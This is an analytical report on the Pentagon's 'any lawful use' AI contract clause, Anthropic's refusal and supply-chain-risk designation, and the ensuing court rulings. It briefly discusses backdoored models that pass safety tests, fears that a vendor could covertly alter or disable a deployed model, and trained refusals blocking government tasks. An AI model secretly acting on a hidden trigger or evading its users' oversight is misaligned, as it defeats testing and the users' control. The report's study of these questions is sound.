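Michael makes a democratic argument for the clause in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon'* (2026). He argues that elected officials have the right to set the rules for military operations, and that a vendor that insists on its usage policy takes over part of the government's job by adding rules Congress never passed. Few people would dispute that elected officials should decide, but a company does not govern anyone by declining to sell a service, and the department can buy from a competitor.

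Michael's answer to this is that the military should not depend on a single supplier. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes him as saying that the military's rules cannot be in the hands of one provider. In February, Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks, so one company's refusal did restrict the military in practice. The argument weakens as the department adds suppliers.

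He also argues that a vendor's veto could fail troops in the middle of a mission. Some attacks leave no time to consult anyone, and his examples are a drone swarm and a hypersonic missile that gives defenders 90 seconds. If a usage policy required a commander to phone a company during an attack, he would be right to reject it. But the directive already allows supervised defenses of this kind, and the court found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once the department has deployed it. A trained refusal could still fail troops at a bad moment, but the clause does not prevent trained refusals.

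Opponents of the clause argue that law changes more slowly than AI. If the law is the only limit left, the department may do harmful things that legislators have not yet thought to prohibit. Bulk data analysis is the best example. Michael replies that Congress, not companies, should close any gaps. Albergotti (2026), in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies*, similarly sees the rule of law as the only real alternative, "shaky as it may sometimes seem". That is a good answer in the long run, but it does little for people whose data the department analyzes before Congress acts. A contractual limit in the meantime would leave Congress free to decide either way.

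The opponents' other premise is that developers know best where their models fail. A source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* says that even developers cannot fully predict a model's behavior and wonders whether a one-in-a-million failure might be catastrophic enough to rule out a use. Axios gives the example of a weapon that stops drone swarms but has a small chance of firing on a civilian flight.

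The department can reply that it does its own testing. According to the court record, the department and cloud companies evaluate each new Claude model before operational use, while Anthropic only responds to feedback and requests. A commander also knows better than a developer what happens if nobody fires. Since each side has information the other lacks, this argument supports sharing test results, and perhaps limits that lapse once a model passes an agreed test. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told DefenseScoop that she hoped for that kind of conversation about safe use. The argument supports a ban on mass surveillance much less strongly, because opponents would be even more worried by a model that carried it out flawlessly.

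### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Before the strategy, in July 2025, the department made agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). According to Axios, OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified systems by February 2026. This was a fairly small concession, since, as one of Axios's sources put it, people on those systems would use the models to make PowerPoint slides, not to develop autonomous weapons.

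A source told Axios that xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" at any classification level, which would cover the classified networks where the military plans operations and selects targets. OpenAI said at the time that classified work would need a new or modified agreement, and Google declined to comment.

OpenAI published its terms on 28 February, the day after Hegseth announced he would exclude Anthropic. Google reached a classified deal in late April, according to Toh and Mullins. The 1 May agreements on classified networks covered OpenAI, Google and five other companies, including SpaceX, which had by then merged with xAI. All seven accepted identical "any lawful use" language, according to Claw Times, a minor outlet that cites The Guardian for part of its report.

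OpenAI's terms are the only ones public in any detail. OpenAI lets the department use its models for "all lawful purposes", but lists "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores (*Our agreement with the Department of War*, 2026). OpenAI amended the surveillance terms on 2 March.

| Issue | Plain lawful-use clause | OpenAI, 28 February | OpenAI, 2 March |
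|---|---|---|---|
| AI analysis of purchased data about Americans | Allowed if lawful | Must comply with existing laws and policies | Barred for domestic surveillance |
| Weapons without a human operator | Allowed if lawful | Barred where law or policy requires human control; no models on devices such as drones | No announced change |
| Vendor's means of enforcement | None | OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own classifiers | No announced change |

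On surveillance, the February contract added almost nothing to a plain "any lawful use" clause. A news article in the AI Incident Database found little reassurance in a promise that intelligence work "will comply with" existing law. That criticism is right, because a lawful-use clause already assumes compliance. The weapons term is similarly weak, since the department can loosen it by changing its own policy. But keeping the models in the cloud is a practical limit. It rules out a drone that carries the model on board, though it still allows a cloud model to send targets to a drone.

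The March amendment goes further by barring domestic surveillance of Americans even with "commercially acquired" personal data. The department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, also need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services. If the earlier reading of the law is correct, OpenAI obtained a ban on something the department could lawfully do, the sort of limit Hegseth had ordered officials to stop accepting.

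The ban may not cover data that analysts collect incidentally, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as covering "deliberate" tracking or monitoring, according to MLex's *OpenAI amends US defense contract that CEO deems 'rushed' in retrospect* (2026). The two sides had reportedly not yet signed the revision on 3 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). If all seven companies did accept identical language in May, it is unclear whether OpenAI's additions survived.

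The arrangement is also in tension with Michael's worry about a veto. OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers, which gives it more direct technical control over the department's use than Anthropic had through purely contractual limits.

### Action in Congress

Lawmakers have so far paid more attention to autonomous weapons than to the wording of AI contracts. In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the department would limit the risks if a new Directive 3000.09 shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force. A Senate panel put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the annual defense bill. The House Armed Services Committee's version, approved on 5 June, would require the department to update its policies on many of the same issues but leave it more discretion.

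The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* attributes the Senate's interest to unease about the administration's AI policies, including Hegseth's January order on vendors. In July it said it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the draft. Neither version is known to have become law. If the Senate's rules passed, they would narrow what counts as "lawful" in every contract with the clause, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them.

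## Anthropic's refusal and the court cases

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the department always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At first the department did not treat this as a security problem, and one of its agencies gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in an order of 27 August 2026. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington largely sided with the department.

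### The negotiations

In fall 2025, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", months before Hegseth made the term general policy. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael from 4 December to 4 March.

Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he thought the law had not kept up with AI, and Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In an email of 15 January he wrote that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. He repeatedly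 offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Concerns about AI's reliability support Anthropic's limit on weapons better than its limit on surveillance. On surveillance, Amodei mainly argued about what the government should be allowed to do. Anthropic was open about this, and said that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department to stay within the law. The emails were polite, but both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled totalitarianism, and gave the New York Times an interview on 12 February. Hegseth made his case in the January speech. These public statements later became central to the court cases.

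### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

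If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. The two threats contradict each other, since the designation implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while using the act implies that it is essential to national defense.

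Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that depended on it, such as the department, had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized the ban.

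Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment on Monday, 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### Michael's case against Anthropic

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. The department would then be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He wrote that the risk had grown from "potentially manageable" to unacceptable during the negotiations. His reasons were that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an approval role in operations, turned hostile in the press, and questioned the use of Claude during active operations.

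The department has a serious argument even without the claim about a remote switch. It can test a model, but the tests can't show what the developer intends. A company that considers certain lawful missions wrong has a motive to train its next model to avoid them, and it could do so without telling anyone. An early Lawfare analysis questioned Hegseth's specific actions but acknowledged that Claude raised concerns about vendor reliability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, stresses the uncertainty created when a vendor of mission-critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government.

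The incidents Michael cited are much less convincing than the general argument. By "approval role" he was referring to a meeting on 4 December at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them if it needed an exception to a red line. A phone call is a poor procedure in the middle of a battle, but Anthropic was offering a way to get exceptions to its limits, and Lin found no evidence that it had asked for any other role in operations.

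The complaint about active operations rested on a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Michael did not name any step Anthropic took to stop the military use at issue, and before the designation, Amodei told the department that he did not object to that use. Space War cites press reports that the military used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Lin's order does not identify the operation the executive had asked about.

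### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic at once, which is why there are two cases, as Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, explains. Both laws let the department exclude a supplier to reduce "supply chain risk", and both require a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. They differ in other ways:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
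|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, malicious functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data theft, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none | Before the exclusion, unless national security is urgent |
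| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the designation under section 3252. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) left the section 4713 exclusion in force. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military purchasing during a war. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

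Lin's August order made most of her March ruling permanent. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process, and misused section 3252. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, as well as its claims against several agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, Henderson had called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She had also pointed out that Congress wrote the statute to deal with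 hostile nations and other bad actors, Courthouse News reported.

### What counts as a supply chain risk

Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert acts such as hacking or planting malicious code. The department's 2012 instructions describe sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic had stated its limits openly and put them in a contract. Lin held that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking questions or being stubborn about terms.

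The D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk under section 4713. Katsas pointed to the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. He also cited the dispute over a military operation, which in his view left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

Both judges could be right about their own statute, because "any person" is wider than "an adversary". The meaning of "otherwise manipulate" is harder to settle. The phrase ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often read such a closing phrase as covering only similar acts. On that reading, a refusal that a developer openly trains into its model is not manipulation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied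 on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words suggest it had different threats in mind.

The wider reading could let the department exclude almost any AI supplier it stopped trusting, because other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI runs its own classifiers on the department's use. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, also sees more uncertainty for contractors (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

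The majority answered that weighing the risks of a new technology is Hegseth's job, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges know less than the department about military software, but Congress wrote a definition and required officials to consider milder measures. Those conditions would hardly limit officials if a loss of trust always satisfied them.

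### A contract term or public criticism

The government may refuse to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes, but it may not punish the company for criticizing it. Lin first asked whether Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. If so, the government had to show that it would have taken the same actions without that speech.

She had plenty of evidence for the first step. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael listed Anthropic's statements to the press among the reasons the risk had grown. The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

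The government replied that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused the term quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had worked under the same restrictions for two years. She also noted that the government now claimed to fear secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract allowed, which meant Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing.

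The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about the section 4713 exclusion. In its view, the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation.

The ultimatum of 24 February is good evidence for the appeals court's version, since Hegseth tied the designation directly to the contract term. But it does little to show that Anthropic posed a real security risk. A company that might sabotage its own model would still be a risk after signing a contract, and Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after the designation.

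The courts disagreed partly because they reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed the designation as well as the president's ban and Hegseth's boycott, which were far too broad to be ordinary purchasing decisions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under section 4713. The finding of retaliation is very convincing for the ban and the boycott, but more open to dispute for a mere refusal to have Claude in military systems.

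### What Anthropic can control after delivery

In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it. It also cannot update Claude the way companies update ordinary software, because each new version is a separate model that the department tests and approves first. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael no longer mentioned interference during an operation and discussed only future versions. The government eventually told Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern".

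Katsas relied on restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude before delivery, so his argument does not depend on a remote switch. His facts are therefore compatible with Lin's. But accepting "all lawful uses" would have changed only the contract and left those restrictions in place. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also came from the commercial version of Claude, whereas the department used Claude Gov.

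The fear of hidden changes in a future model is more reasonable. Models trained to misbehave on a trigger have passed standard safety tests, so the department's testing may not catch deliberate tampering. But this is true of every supplier's models, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining reason for treating Claude differently was its distrust of Anthropic.

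### Notice and procedure

The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. The D.C. Circuit was satisfied that the department notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the exclusion. Lin held that, without a real emergency, the department should have given the company that chance before excluding it. She relied partly on a ruling the D.C. Circuit had made nine days earlier in favor of Hesai, a firm the department had labeled a Chinese military company.

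Michael's main fear rested on a misunderstanding of how Claude runs on the department's systems, which Anthropic could have corrected in one meeting. Under the department's regulations, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company he was assessing. Lin found nothing in the record on what milder measures anyone had considered.

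### What the rulings mean for the lawful-use policy

Neither ruling strikes down the "any lawful use" clause. Lin stressed that the department is free to choose its AI vendors, so it can insist on the clause and buy elsewhere if a developer refuses. But under her ruling, the government may not use Anthropic's refusal as a pretext for driving the company out of other work.

The appeals court's ruling gives the department a much stronger means of enforcement. Section 4713 also covers subcontracts, so the department can keep a developer's model out of products that other companies build for the military. Without this power, a developer could refuse the clause and still supply the military through contractors such as Palantir, which is how Claude reached many military users. The government told Lin that ordinary purchasing rules would not solve this problem. She replied that Michael's memorandum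 had not raised the problem and that existing rules already limit subcontracts with barred companies.

The September ruling therefore makes refusing the clause much riskier for other developers. They could lose their sales to defense contractors as well as their own contracts with the department.

### Removal, Mythos and the pending appeals

In early March the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days. Lin dates the order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives 6 March. The period ended at the start of September, but the department has not announced whether it finished the removal. It clearly could not stop using the products at once, since Central Command was using Claude to select targets in Iran when the order went out.

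The phase-out period was the main exception to the ban. According to MeriTalk, after Lin's March injunction and the D.C. Circuit's April order, contractors could not use Claude on defense contracts, but they and civilian agencies could use it for other work. The September decision did not extend the exclusion to civilian agencies. Even so, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely. For a company that does both defense and other work, this may be simpler than proving that it never used Claude on a defense project.

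The government meanwhile kept working with Anthropic. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which offered its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. News reports cited in Lin's order said that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos, although the NSA is part of the department that had just excluded Anthropic. Lin saw this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. The government gave her no evidence to explain the different treatment, though a defender of the exclusion could argue that finding software flaws is less dangerous than choosing targets.

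On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it. The prediction rests on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive. But three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare.

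The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. No appeal against her August ruling is publicly known.
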